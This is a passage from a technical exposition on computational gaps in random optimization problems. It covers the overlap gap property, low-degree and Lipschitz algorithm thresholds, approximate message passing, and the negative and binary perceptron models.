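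The effect of m is easiest to calculate for number partitioning, where the task is to split N random weights into two groups with nearly equal totals. Ignoring smaller factors, the best split has a difference of about 2^(−N). Suppose we want a difference of 2^(−αN), with α between 0 and 1. A given split is this good with probability of about 2^(−αN), and m distinct splits are all this good with probability of about 2^(−mαN). There are 2^N choices for the first split, but relatively few for the others if they must all be close to it. The expected number of such groups is therefore roughly

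2^[(1 − mα)N],

which tends to zero if α > 1/m. Pairs have a gap only for α above 1/2, but groups of ten have one for α above 1/10. The best algorithm in Gamarnik's 2021 survey reaches only differences that correspond to α = 0, so at this scale the gap begins right where the algorithm stops.

Researchers use a gap for m solutions by starting with m copies of one input and gradually changing them into m independent inputs. A stable algorithm's outputs start identical and slowly move apart. Researchers must also show that all the pairwise overlaps are in the band at the same time. In some problems, this follows from symmetry and the fact that the overlaps vary little at random. In others, researchers run the algorithm on many more copies and select m suitable outputs using Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in large collections.

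This method gives much better thresholds in several problems. In the independent set problem, the goal is to find a large group of people with no friendships among them, when each person has only a few friends on average. The argument with pairs rules out stable algorithms that find more than about 85% of the largest possible set, and larger groups lower this to 50%, which known algorithms achieve. In random K-SAT, each condition forbids one of the 2^K settings of K randomly chosen true-or-false variables. When K is large, solutions exist up to about 2^K · log 2 conditions per variable, but stable algorithms fail above order 2^K · (log K)/K, and the best known algorithm reaches the same order. Newer versions of the property use less symmetric groups, including a branching tree of solutions that gives exact thresholds for some models.

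### Which algorithms the argument covers

A low-degree polynomial algorithm computes each coordinate of its output as a polynomial in the data, and its stability depends on the degree D. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard bound for Gaussian data. If the output has an average squared length of one, moving from s = 0 to s = η changes the output by an average squared distance of at most 2Dη. With D = 10 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.02, or a distance of about 0.14.

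This class includes approximate message passing, which alternates matrix multiplications with simple functions of each coordinate. Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein (2020), in *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits*, explain that constant-degree polynomials can imitate the message-passing algorithms that perform best on the p-spin model. They also study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. Two runs on slightly different inputs separate at most exponentially fast, so the output is stable if the running time is fixed. They prove that, for even p ≥ 4, neither Langevin dynamics nor its noiseless version gets arbitrarily close to the optimum of the spherical p-spin model in any fixed time. They conjecture that Langevin dynamics needs exponential time, but their method can't prove this.

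Other algorithms may not be stable. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, give linear programs as an example. A small change in the constraints can move the best point to a distant corner of the polytope. So even if the negative perceptron had a gap, the gap would limit the linear program only if someone also proved that the program is stable on random data.

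Another weakness of the basic argument is that a single failure anywhere in the sequence avoids the contradiction. With 1,000 people, the clique sequence has 499,500 steps, so the simplest version rules out only algorithms that fail on fewer than about one club in 500,000. For polynomials of degree 10 in the p-spin model, the theorem of Gamarnik and colleagues applies only to algorithms with a failure rate below about one in two billion. A practical algorithm could fail far more often and still be useful.

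Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, largely removed this weakness. They found a lower bound on the probability that the algorithm is stable and succeeds on the whole sequence, instead of adding up the failure probabilities. If the probability that the gap is absent is smaller than this bound, there is a contradiction. This let them prove that the success probability of low-degree polynomials tends to zero for several problems, including random K-SAT and finding large independent sets. For these two problems, the theorem covers any degree that grows more slowly than the number of variables or vertices. Polynomials of degree D are often a good guide to what algorithms can do in time of about e^D, so the theorem suggests that these problems take exponential time. But this correspondence is a heuristic with known exceptions.

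### Easy problems with a gap

A random XOR equation fixes whether the sum of a few randomly chosen bits is even or odd. Systems of these equations have the overlap gap property, yet Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time. Gaussian elimination can be very unstable. For example, suppose the equations are x_1 = 0, x_1 + x_2 = 0, x_2 + x_3 = 0 and so on, where an even sum counts as 0 and an odd sum as 1. Changing the first equation to x_1 = 1 flips every bit of the solution. Li and Schramm write that researchers mostly dismissed this example because algebraic structure also causes other methods of predicting average-case hardness to fail.

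Li and Schramm's own example is finding a shortest path between two given points in a random network, which standard textbook algorithms do quickly. The network has n points, and each pair is linked with probability C(log n)/n for some C > 1. The shortest path has about log n / log log n links. Li and Schramm prove that two paths close to this length are either identical or share only a small fraction of their links. If two such paths shared half their links, for example, the remaining links would form a short loop near one of the end points, and such loops are rare.

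Low-degree polynomials can also solve a version of this problem. For each link, the polynomial considers every possible path of a suitable length that uses it, and multiplies together a 1 for each link of the path that is present and a 0 for each that is missing. The product is 1 only if the whole path exists, so the sum of these products counts the paths through that link. The polynomial's degree is the path length, which is of order log n / log log n. Its value almost perfectly predicts whether the link lies on a path of the chosen length. However, the polynomial marks the links of all such paths without choosing one, so Li and Schramm acknowledge that it doesn't strictly meet the definition of success in their lower bound.

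The theorems about stable algorithms hold without any unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, and neither example contradicts them. The examples only show that a problem can be easy even though all stable algorithms fail on it. Li and Schramm prove that no sufficiently stable algorithm can find near-shortest paths with very high probability, and that polynomials of any fixed degree fail with at least some constant probability. These bounds don't apply to the polynomial that works, because its degree grows with n.

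Huang and Sellke's work suggests how to tell when a gap is good evidence of hardness. Their argument rules out polynomials of degree well below log(1/p), where p is the probability that the gap is absent. For shortest paths, Li and Schramm's bound on p is of order log log n / log n, which would rule out only degrees well below log log n, and the polynomial that succeeds has a much higher degree. In many problems with n random variables, p is exponentially small in n, so the argument rules out degrees almost as high as n. Huang and Sellke tentatively propose trusting a gap only if p shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. This criterion would exclude shortest paths, but they note that XOR equations remain an exception.

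### Typical solutions and the negative perceptron

The argument needs a gap between all pairs of solutions, meaning that no two solutions have an intermediate overlap. A gap between typical pairs, which are drawn uniformly at random, isn't enough, because a tiny fraction of the solutions may still have intermediate overlaps and an algorithm may be able to find them. In the perceptron with binary weights, for example, physicists expect a gap between typical pairs at every positive density, yet algorithms find solutions at some densities.

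Most of what we know about overlaps in the negative perceptron concerns typical pairs of solutions. Annesi and colleagues used the replica method to calculate where the overlaps of such pairs have a gap, and found one in part of the region with sufficiently negative margins. *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* (2020) presents a message-passing algorithm that provably finds solutions if typical pairs have no gap. The guarantee doesn't apply when there is a gap, but this doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

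Some of these problems are easy even though typical pairs of solutions have a gap. At some densities and margins, adding random examples or raising the margin makes the gap disappear. The message-passing algorithm then solves this stricter problem, and its solution also satisfies the original constraints. Annesi and colleagues conclude that the full overlap gap property should fail in this part of the region. Their method doesn't work for higher densities at very negative margins, so a full gap could still exist there. Where typical pairs have no gap, the set of all pairs has none either, so a gap can't explain why gradient descent fails in those cases.

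## Message passing and the exact limit for Lipschitz algorithms

Approximate message passing may find solutions of the negative perceptron at densities where gradient descent fails. If the overlaps between typical solutions have no gap near the satisfiability threshold δ_s, one such algorithm should work almost up to δ_s, and the strong form of the conjecture would hold at those margins. For Gaussian data, a 2026 theorem describes exactly what the best Lipschitz algorithm can achieve. It has not yet produced a numerical threshold for the negative perceptron, so it doesn't settle whether the model has a computational gap.

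### Approximate message passing

Let A be the n × d matrix whose rows are y_i x_i/√d. Approximate message passing keeps one number per dimension in a vector u and one number per example in a vector v, and updates them in turn:

v^k = A u^k − f(v^(k−1))

u^(k+1) = Aᵀ f(v^k) − b_k u^k

The function f acts on each entry separately, and b_k is the sum of the derivatives f′(v_i^k), divided by d. The entries of A u^k are the examples' projections onto u^k, up to scaling. Each round computes these projections, applies f to get a weight for each example, and adds up the weighted examples to get a new u.

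The subtracted terms remove each example's feedback on itself. Since u^k contains Aᵀf(v^(k−1)), the product A u^k contains AAᵀf(v^(k−1)). Each row of A has length close to one, so each example's entry of f(v^(k−1)) returns to that example with a weight of about one. The entries for the other examples contribute many small random terms, whose sum is close to Gaussian noise. With the feedback removed, the entries of v^k look like independent Gaussian draws, even though the algorithm has used the same data in every round.

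This makes the algorithm's behaviour predictable. As d grows, the entries of u^k and v^k both have variance τ_k, where

τ_(k+1) = δ · E[f(√τ_k · G)²]

and G is a standard Gaussian variable. This recursion is called state evolution, and it replaces a simulation in d dimensions with a calculation about one number. The projections themselves are A u^k = v^k + f(v^(k−1)), which is Gaussian noise plus the previous push. By choosing f, the algorithm can shift projections away from values that violate their constraints.

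### Many small steps

In the incremental form of the algorithm, f can depend on all earlier rounds and is chosen so that each change in u is nearly orthogonal to everything before it. The squared lengths of the changes therefore approximately add. For example, if each step adds 0.001 to the average squared entry of u, 600 steps raise it from 0.3 to 0.9. The number of steps depends on the accuracy required but not on d, so the running time is proportional to nd.

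In *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron*, El Alaoui and Sellke apply this idea in three stages:

1. Run ordinary approximate message passing until the average squared entry of u equals the smallest overlap between typical solutions. This stage is necessary because the constraints are one-sided, which makes the solutions lean in a common direction. If the constraints limited only the size of each projection, the algorithm could start from zero.
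2. Take small orthogonal steps until the average squared entry equals q̄, the largest overlap between typical solutions. The replica formula for the volume of solutions supplies the function f.
3. Solve a convex problem to find the nearest vector that satisfies every constraint. This removes the small violations that remain.

The method relies on the solutions forming clusters within clusters, like the branches of a tree. The first stage finds the root, and the second moves down one branch. If typical solutions have no overlap gap, the tree branches at every overlap between the smallest and the largest. The identities that keep the steps at the right length hold only at overlaps that occur between typical solutions, so the analysis fails where there is a gap.

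Even without a gap, the theorem guarantees slightly less than a solution. The output satisfies every constraint, but its length is √q̄ < 1, on a scale where solutions have length one. El Alaoui and Sellke expect it to lie at the centre of a cluster of solutions, and write that reaching a full-length solution from there "seems to require new ideas". Stretching the output to length one makes its negative projections more negative. With κ = −0.5 and q̄ = 0.81, for example, the stretched vector is only guaranteed a margin of about −0.56.

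This loss should vanish near δ_s, where they expect q̄ to approach one. At lower densities, one can again solve a stricter problem to bring q̄ closer to one. For example, if κ = −0.5, one could aim for a margin of −0.49 and add random examples until the density is just below δ_s(−0.49). The stretched output would then meet the original margin as long as q̄ was at least about 0.96. So if there is no overlap gap just below δ_s, message passing should solve the problem at any density below δ_s. In that case, δ_alg would equal δ_s, and the failures of gradient descent would be specific to that algorithm.

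Whether the condition holds seems to depend on the margin. El Alaoui and Sellke, following earlier work in physics, expected it to hold at every negative margin, from some density up to δ_s. The later replica calculation by Annesi and colleagues found a gap in part of the region where the margin is sufficiently negative. The case for δ_alg = δ_s is therefore strongest at mildly negative margins. It is still conditional because El Alaoui and Sellke do not prove the condition for any pair of κ and δ, and their algorithm needs the solution of the replica formula as input.

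State evolution also requires random data. For arbitrary inputs of norm √d, El Alaoui and Sellke cite an efficient algorithm from 2020 that reaches a margin of about −√(2 log δ) when δ, the number of examples per dimension, is at least 16. At δ = 36.4 that margin is about −2.7, compared with an estimated optimum of −1.5 for random inputs.

### Which projections an algorithm can reach

Projecting the n examples onto a unit vector θ gives n numbers. If θ is chosen without looking at the data, their distribution is close to a standard Gaussian. A solution of the negative perceptron is an exceptional θ for which none of these numbers is below κ. Montanari and Zhou consider the more general question of which distributions are possible, and work out which ones a two-stage message-passing algorithm can reach.

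The second stage again builds θ from small orthogonal steps. A step of squared length s changes each example's projection by

(1 + φ) · √s · (a new standard Gaussian number).

With φ = 0, the projection changes as it would for a random direction. The algorithm can choose a different φ for each example, based on how that example's projection has moved so far. The only restriction is that φ² must average at most 1/δ over all examples at every step. At 36.4 examples per dimension, this limits the root-mean-square value of φ to 0.17, so the algorithm can change a typical step size by only about 17%. The first stage adds a starting value to each projection, with similar limits.

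A simple rule shows how this budget works in the negative perceptron. The rule skips the first stage and keeps φ at zero until an example's projection falls to κ. It then sets φ to −1, which freezes the projection there. Each frozen example has φ² = 1 and every other example has φ² = 0, so the budget allows the rule to freeze a fraction 1/δ of the n examples, which is d examples. This limit matches the geometry, because keeping a projection frozen requires all later steps to be orthogonal to that example's input, and there are only d dimensions.

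With very small steps, each projection follows a Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Such a path reaches κ before the end with probability 2Φ(κ), twice the probability that it ends below κ. The rule therefore works up to a density of 1/(2Φ(κ)), which is half the linear program's threshold and about 7.5 at κ = −1.5. Half of the examples the rule freezes would have ended above κ anyway, so a better rule would slow projections more selectively. The theorem allows any rule within the budget, but it guarantees only that the final distribution is close to the intended one, so some small violations can remain.

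Montanari and Zhou also compare their algorithm's result with the best that any direction can achieve. Suppose each projection gets a score, such as zero if it meets its constraint and minus the size of the violation if it doesn't. Under some technical assumptions, the best average score their algorithm can reach from a given first stage is the minimum of a formula over a set of functions. The replica prediction for the true optimum is the minimum of the same formula, but only over functions that are non-negative and never decrease. The two values agree if there is no overlap gap, which here means the function giving the replica minimum strictly increases after the first stage. If there is a gap, the values may differ, and the algorithm would then fall short of the optimum.

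### The best a Lipschitz algorithm can do

Brice Huang, Mark Sellke and Nike Sun prove a matching upper limit in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*. They consider algorithms that take a data matrix X and return a vector whose average squared length is d. Such an algorithm is L-Lipschitz if, for any two data matrices,

‖output(X) − output(X′)‖ ≤ L · ‖X − X′‖.

The constant L can be arbitrarily large but must not grow with d. If X and X′ are random and their entries have correlation p, the average squared distance between the outputs is at most 2L²(1 − p)d. With L = 10 and p = 0.9999, this bound is 2% of the output's squared length. Message passing belongs to this class as long as its number of steps stays fixed as d grows.

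The result is simplest when the score depends only on the size of each projection and not on its sign. Each example's projection then follows a path X(t) that starts at zero and obeys

dX(t) = σ_t dB(t), for t from 0 to 1,

where B is a Brownian motion and the step size σ_t ≥ 0 can depend on the path so far. The step sizes have to satisfy

E[(σ_t − 1)²] ≤ 1/δ at every time t.

Lipschitz algorithms can approximate a distribution of projection sizes to any desired accuracy if and only if it is the distribution of |X(1)| for some allowed σ, or a limit of such distributions. The constraint on σ is the same as Montanari and Zhou's, with σ = 1 + φ. Finding the best average score is now a stochastic control problem, in which one steers a random path by choosing σ as the path unfolds. It involves a single path, however many examples and dimensions the original problem has.

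If the algorithm chose its next step without using the data, the changes in the n projections would be independent Gaussian numbers. A well-chosen step can correct these changes, but it has only d coordinates, and random matrix theory limits the average squared correction to d/n = 1/δ. Changing an example's step size from 1 to σ requires an average squared correction of (σ − 1)². The 1/δ limit applies to each step separately, so a smaller correction in one step doesn't allow a larger one later.

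The negative perceptron has one-sided constraints and needs a more general version of the theorem. The path can then also have a drift b_t, which moves projections systematically up or down, and the budget becomes

E[b_t² + ((t·p(t))′/p(t)) · (σ_t − 1)²] ≤ 1/δ.

The function p describes how quickly the algorithm's output changes as its input changes, and a single limit applies to the drift and the changes in step size combined. Montanari and Zhou instead handle one-sided constraints through their first stage. Huang, Sellke and Sun consider it natural to conjecture that the two classes of algorithms are equally powerful.

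### An example with a known answer

If σ is constant, the largest value that the budget allows is

σ = 1 + 1/√δ.

The path is then a Brownian motion with every step scaled up by the same factor, σ = 1 + 1/√δ, so X(1) is Gaussian with variance σ². With four examples per dimension (δ = 4), σ is 1.5 and the variance is 2.25, whereas a random direction would give a variance of 1.

Random matrix theory gives the same limit without any reference to algorithms. The average squared projection onto a unit vector θ is ‖Xθ‖²/n. Its maximum over all θ is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX divided by n, which for Gaussian data is close to

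(√n + √d)²/n = (1 + 1/√δ)².

So for this goal a Lipschitz algorithm can reach the true optimum, and there is no computational gap. This is expected because the best direction is the leading eigenvector of XᵀX, which standard methods find quickly. The problem is easy at every density even though it is non-convex, since it maximizes a convex function over a sphere. For δ > 1, the other extreme, σ = 1 − 1/√δ, gives the smallest possible variance, which is 0.25 with four examples per dimension.

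A perceptron constraint is harder to satisfy because it requires different step sizes for different examples. An algorithm has to slow down the projections that are close to violating their constraints without slowing the others, and the best way to do this changes over time. Such control problems generally need a numerical solution.

The budget is smaller if every weight has to be +1 or −1. Each coordinate of the solution follows a random path that must end at one of these two values. If w_t is the step size of that path, with E[w_t²] = 1, the right-hand side of the budget becomes (E[w_t])²/δ. For example, if half of the coordinates have stopped moving at some time and the rest move √2 times as fast, E[w_t] is about 0.71. Its square is 1/2, so the budget at that time is halved.

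### A tree of solutions

The proof that no Lipschitz algorithm can do better uses the branching overlap gap property, which Huang and Sellke developed in earlier work. Where the basic overlap gap argument looks for a pair of solutions, this version looks for a whole tree:

1. Build a tree of data sets. Each one has many children, and each child adds its own independent Gaussian noise to the data of its parent. The data sets at the ends of the branches all have the correct distribution, and two of them have more in common the later their branches separate.
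2. Run the algorithm on every data set at the end of a branch. Because the algorithm is Lipschitz, the overlap between two outputs is almost entirely determined by where their branches separate.
3. If the algorithm reliably achieved some score, its outputs would form a tree of high-scoring vectors with exactly these overlaps.
4. Prove that no such tree exists once the score is too high.

Many branches are needed because the algorithm has already used the data to choose its current position. The probability that a fixed position allows an unusually good next step is roughly e^(−cd) for some constant c, but a sphere in d dimensions contains exponentially many distinguishable positions, so one of them may allow such a step. With k branches, the same position has to allow k good steps in nearly orthogonal directions. This has probability roughly e^(−ckd), which for large k is too small for even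 one such position to exist. The limit on the next step can therefore be calculated as if the current position were independent of the data.

In their proof, Huang, Sellke and Sun follow only one path down this tree. They reveal the data gradually through noise that shrinks to zero, and at each time t they compute the expected final output given what they have revealed so far. The projections onto this expected output form the path X(t), and the calculation for each small step gives the budget. Every Lipschitz algorithm thus corresponds to some path within the budget.

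The proof of the other direction starts with any path within the budget and constructs a message-passing algorithm that follows it. The algorithm adds artificial noise to the data and removes it gradually, so it goes through the same sequence of noisy data sets as the proof of the first direction. Since both directions give the same paths and budget, the upper and lower results match exactly. Once the rule for σ is known, the algorithm takes on the order of d² arithmetic operations.

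This argument shows that, for any fixed L, the probability that an L-Lipschitz algorithm beats the limit by a fixed amount is exponentially small in d. The simplest overlap gap proofs, by contrast, rule out only algorithms that almost never fail. The argument also doesn't require knowing which projections exist, which is still an open problem.

### From small errors to none

The theorem gives the best average score for any score function that is bounded and continuous. The fraction of satisfied constraints is not continuous, because it jumps when a projection crosses κ. One can instead use minus the size of the violation, with a minimum of −1. But the average score can be close to zero even when some constraints fail. With 10,000 examples, the average violation is only 0.001 if 100 of them miss the margin by 0.1 each and the rest satisfy it.

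For continuous weights, the convex problem in El Alaoui and Sellke's third stage can remove small violations without moving the vector far. According to Huang, Sellke and Sun, a rounding argument by Jian Ding and Nike Sun shows that allowing small errors also does not change the existence thresholds of such models. They leave the consequences for algorithmic thresholds to a companion paper, which they listed as in preparation in September 2026. In November, Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, noted that finding the threshold for binary weights would still require more work, including solving the control problem numerically.

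Some polynomial-time algorithms may also exceed the limit, because they may be too sensitive to their input for the theorem to cover. Linear programming is possibly one of them. Montanari and Zhou expect, by analogy with related physics models, that no polynomial-time algorithm does better than message passing on problems of this type, but nobody has proved this.

Knowing the exact threshold for the best Lipschitz algorithm would not be enough to prove a gap in the negative perceptron. At κ = −1.5, a threshold clearly below 36.4 would be strong evidence that solutions exist that these algorithms cannot find, but a proof would also need a better lower bound on δ_s than the current 15.

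## Binary weights: most solutions are isolated, yet some can be found

The perceptron seems to have a computational gap when every weight must be +1 or −1, even at zero margin. With continuous weights, a linear program solves the zero-margin problem at every density below Cover's threshold of 2 examples per weight. Solutions with binary weights exist up to about 0.833 examples per weight, but the best algorithm with a proven guarantee works only up to about 0.327, and the best heuristics seem to stop near 0.77. The binary model therefore satisfies the weak form of the conjecture and probably fails the strong one. Almost all of its solutions lie far from every other solution. Two theorems from 2026 show that broad classes of algorithms cannot reliably find such isolated solutions, and the algorithms that succeed find much rarer ones instead.

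### One-sided and symmetric constraints

Let θ be a list of d signs, and let the inputs x_i be Gaussian as before. (Random labels do not change the distribution of Gaussian inputs, so the formulas below omit them.) The one-sided binary perceptron requires

⟨x_i, θ⟩/√d ≥ κ for every example i.

Dividing by √d gives θ length one, so this is the earlier perceptron with far fewer vectors to choose from. The symmetric binary perceptron instead requires

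|⟨x_i, θ⟩|/√d ≤ κ for every example i.

The symmetric model describes a balancing task. Suppose a trial has d patients and n measurements of each patient, such as age and blood pressure. A solution splits the patients into two groups whose totals are nearly equal for every measurement. Number partitioning is the case with a single measurement.

### Zero margin: 0.833 against 0.327

At κ = 0, the expected number of solutions of the one-sided model is 2^(d − n), so there can be at most about one example per weight. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard used the replica method to calculate that the true threshold is lower, at about 0.833. Ding and Sun later proved that solutions exist below this value, and Huang proved that none exist above it, each assuming a numerical condition. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, report that a recent computer-assisted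 proof by Shmalo removes the remaining assumptions and puts the threshold δ_s between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

Algorithms have been proven to work only at densities far below this value. In 1998 Kim and Roche proved that a method based on repeated majority votes works below 0.005. In *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*, Li, Schramm and Zhou reached 0.1 with a linear program similar to the one for the negative perceptron. Each weight in their program can take any value between −1 and 1. The program's solution is a corner of the allowed region, where about d of the constraints hold with equality. If there are few examples, most of those constraints are the limits on single weights, so most weights are already +1 or −1. A random walk then moves the remaining weights until they also reach +1 or −1, without breaking any of the examples' constraints. Jo and Lee have since more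 than tripled the proven density.

| At κ = 0 | Examples per weight | Examples for 10,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated majority votes | 0.005 | 50 |
| Linear program, then rounding | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Choosing signs one at a time | 0.327 | 3,270 |
| Message passing, in simulations | about 0.74 | 7,400 |
| Solutions exist | 0.833 | 8,330 |

Stojnic (2026), in *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron*, puts the limit of the best available algorithms at 0.75 to 0.77, slightly above the value in the table. Nobody has proved that these heuristics work at such densities. If they do, most of the distance between 0.327 and 0.833 is due to missing proofs, and the true gap is less than a tenth of the range in which solutions exist.

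### Choosing one sign at a time

Jo and Lee's algorithm is an online algorithm. It reads the data one column at a time, where column k holds the kth coordinate of every example, and it must fix the sign θ_k before it reads the next column. For each example it keeps a running total,

X_i(k) = (θ_1 x_i1 + … + θ_k x_ik)/√d,

which has to be at least κ after the last column. For each new column, the algorithm does the following:

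1. Give every example a push, which is larger if its running total is in danger of ending below κ.
2. Multiply each entry of the column by that example's push, and add up the results.
3. Choose θ_k = +1 if the sum is positive and θ_k = −1 if it is negative.

Suppose three examples have pushes of 1, 1 and 3, and the next column contains 0.5, 0.8 and −0.6. The sum of these entries, weighted by the pushes, is −0.5, so the algorithm chooses −1, which raises the third total and lowers the other two. Step 3 gives the strongest push. When a weaker one is enough, the algorithm chooses +1 for some negative sums. Near the end, it pushes each total that is still too low by its shortfall divided by the remaining time, so that all n constraints hold at once.

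One sign can do only so much. The component of a Gaussian column along a fixed direction has an average size of √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the best choice of sign makes this component positive every time. Spread over n examples, this limits the average squared push to 2/(πδ). As in the theorem about Lipschitz algorithms, each running total then follows a Brownian motion that the algorithm can steer within a budget. If E_⋆(κ) is the smallest budget that can bring every path to κ or higher, the online threshold is

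δ_on(κ) = 2/(π · E_⋆(κ)).

For κ = 0, Jo and Lee prove with computer assistance that E_⋆ lies between 1.736 and 1.944, so δ_on lies between 0.327 and 0.367. Above δ_on, no online algorithm succeeds with high probability, even with unlimited computing time, because online algorithms must choose signs before reading the rest of the data. An algorithm that reads all the data first does not have this restriction, so 0.367 is not an upper bound on δ_alg.

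The gap depends strongly on the margin. For large positive κ, the online threshold and δ_s are both close to 2/(πκ²), so there is almost no gap. For very negative κ, solutions exist up to about (log 2)/Φ(κ), but Jo and Lee's algorithm and the linear program with rounding both reach only the order of 1/(κ²Φ(κ)). They fall short by a factor of order κ², compared with log|κ| for the linear program with continuous weights. Li, Schramm and Zhou prove that stable algorithms fail from the order of (log|κ|)²/(κ²Φ(κ)), so an algorithm that closes most of this gap would probably have to be unstable.

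### Almost every solution is isolated

At every positive density, all but a vanishing fraction of solutions are isolated, meaning that every other solution differs in at least a fixed fraction of the d weights. This property, called strong freezing, is unusual. In random K-SAT, for example, the solutions separate into distant groups only above some positive density, and those groups can still contain many solutions. Perkins and Xu, and independently Abbe, Li and Sly, proved strong freezing for the symmetric model. Li and Schoenbach report that a later proof covers the one-sided model at every margin.

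A rough count shows why freezing occurs even at low densities. Flipping one weight of a solution at κ = 0 moves each projection up or down by a distance of order 1/√d, which takes some of the smallest ones below zero. If the projections were initially distributed like the positive half of a Gaussian, the flip breaks about 0.64·δ·√d constraints on average, or 32 for 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples.

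Flipping more weights breaks more constraints, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of flips. If one flips a small fraction ε of the weights, the chance that every constraint stays satisfied is about e^(−0.64·δ·√ε·d), while the number of ways to choose the flips is only about e^(ε·log(1/ε)·d). For small enough ε, √ε is much larger than ε·log(1/ε), so the expected number of other solutions at that distance tends to zero however small δ is. Continuous weights avoid this problem because they can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

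Several algorithms find solutions at positive densities, even though strong freezing seems to suggest that the search should always be hard, because an isolated solution has no neighbouring solutions to guide an algorithm that improves its weights step by step.

### Rare clusters of solutions

Almost all solutions are isolated, but in 2015 Baldassi and colleagues suggested that an exponentially small fraction could form large, well-connected clusters, and that algorithms could succeed by finding those clusters. Algorithms for the continuous negative perceptron also tend to find solutions much rarer than typical ones.

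Abbe, Li and Sly proved that such clusters exist in the symmetric model. At low enough densities, one connected cluster contains solutions that differ in nearly every weight, and a variant of Kim and Roche's algorithm finds it. Their guarantee for the algorithm holds only up to densities of order κ^10 when κ is small, which at κ = 0.1, ignoring constants, is one example for every ten billion weights.

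They also proved that somewhat smaller clusters, which still span a fixed fraction of the weights, exist at every density below δ_s. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* that this makes the computational gap harder to explain, because large clusters exist even at densities where every known algorithm fails. An algorithm must also be able to reach a cluster. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) describes numerical studies of the one-sided model in which the best algorithms stop finding solutions near the density where, according to replica calculations, the largest connected structure breaks up.

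### Why algorithms miss the isolated solutions

The clusters explain the success of algorithms only if isolated solutions are truly hard to find. Gong and colleagues proved in 2026 that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842, at any density and margin. Their argument does not use an overlap gap, because requiring both solutions in a pair to be isolated makes the probabilities very hard to calculate. It works as follows:

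1. Run the algorithm on one data set, then change the data very slightly to get a second data set.
2. Draw a small ball around the first output. By stability, the output on the second data set is almost the same. If the algorithm finds an isolated solution of the second data set, the ball therefore contains exactly one solution of that data set.
3. Divide the ball into two parts, each with a reasonable chance of containing a solution of the second data set. This is possible because an isolated solution only barely satisfies some constraint, so after the change in the data, no single vector in the ball is a solution with probability much above one half.
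4. Similar vectors tend to satisfy the same constraints. By a result called Pitt's inequality, a solution in one part therefore makes a solution in the other part at least as likely as before. So the ball sometimes contains two solutions, which limits how often it can contain exactly one.

If the algorithm succeeds with probability S, the parts can be chosen so that both contain solutions with probability at least 2S²/9. This probability cannot exceed 1 − S, so S is at most (3√17 − 9)/4, or about 0.842.

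The theorem covers polynomials of any degree well below d/log d, which suggests that finding isolated solutions reliably takes nearly exponential time. It does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds them with probability 0.8. Repeating such an algorithm would not obviously help, because there is no known fast way to check that a solution is isolated. But Gong and colleagues also prove that if a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability tending to one, the probability that this solution is isolated tends to zero. This result applies to Kim and Roche's algorithm, which Gamarnik and colleagues proved to be stable.

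Nobody has shown that Jo and Lee's algorithm is stable in this sense. Li and Schoenbach fill this gap with a theorem about online algorithms, which find isolated solutions with vanishing probability at every density and margin. Even an isolation distance slightly above (log d)^4 flips is enough. Their proof looks at the last r columns, where r is smaller than the isolation distance:

1. Given the signs already fixed, at most one choice of the last r signs can produce an isolated solution, since two such solutions would differ in at most r places.
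2. The last r columns are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to come first among them. An algorithm that reliably gives every column its one correct sign must therefore also do so when that column comes first. For a suitable r, this means that all the last r signs almost always agree with a single rule, which the algorithm had settled before reading any of those columns.
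3. Under a fixed rule, the last r columns contribute a sum of independent random vectors, which behaves like a Gaussian vector when r is large.
4. Because only one choice of signs works, flipping any one of them must break a constraint. The sum must therefore lie in a thin layer at the edge of the allowed region. A Gaussian vector lands there with a probability that tends to zero.

Combined with strong freezing, the two theorems imply that online algorithms, and stable algorithms that nearly always succeed, find only atypical solutions. This supports the explanation based on rare clusters. It does not establish the density above which algorithms must fail, since the theorems are consistent with an algorithm finding clustered solutions at every density below δ_s.

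### The symmetric model at small margins

For the symmetric model, counting the expected number of solutions gives the exact satisfiability threshold. With G a standard Gaussian variable, it is

δ_s(κ) = 1/(−log₂ P(|G| ≤ κ)).

Counting solutions works here because −θ is a solution whenever θ is, so the solutions are not biased toward a common direction, unlike those in the one-sided model.

For small κ, δ_s is close to 1/log₂(1/κ), but an online algorithm by Bansal and Spencer works only for δ up to order κ². Gamarnik and colleagues use an overlap gap for groups of solutions to prove that stable algorithms fail once δ reaches order κ²·log₂(1/κ). The last two rows of the table omit the unknown constants.

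| Density | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions exist up to | 0.274 | 0.143 |
| Stable algorithms fail from the order of | 0.033 | 0.00066 |
| Bansal and Spencer's algorithm works up to the order of | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With 10,000 weights and κ = 0.1, solutions exist for up to about 2,740 examples, while a density of κ² corresponds to only 100. The ratio between them, about 27, rises to more than 1,400 when κ falls to 0.01. Constant factors could change these ratios considerably, but not the trend. Gamarnik and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat κ² by more than logarithmic factors. They add that algorithms for perceptrons have been studied much less than those for K-SAT, especially at small margins, so a surprise is more likely here.

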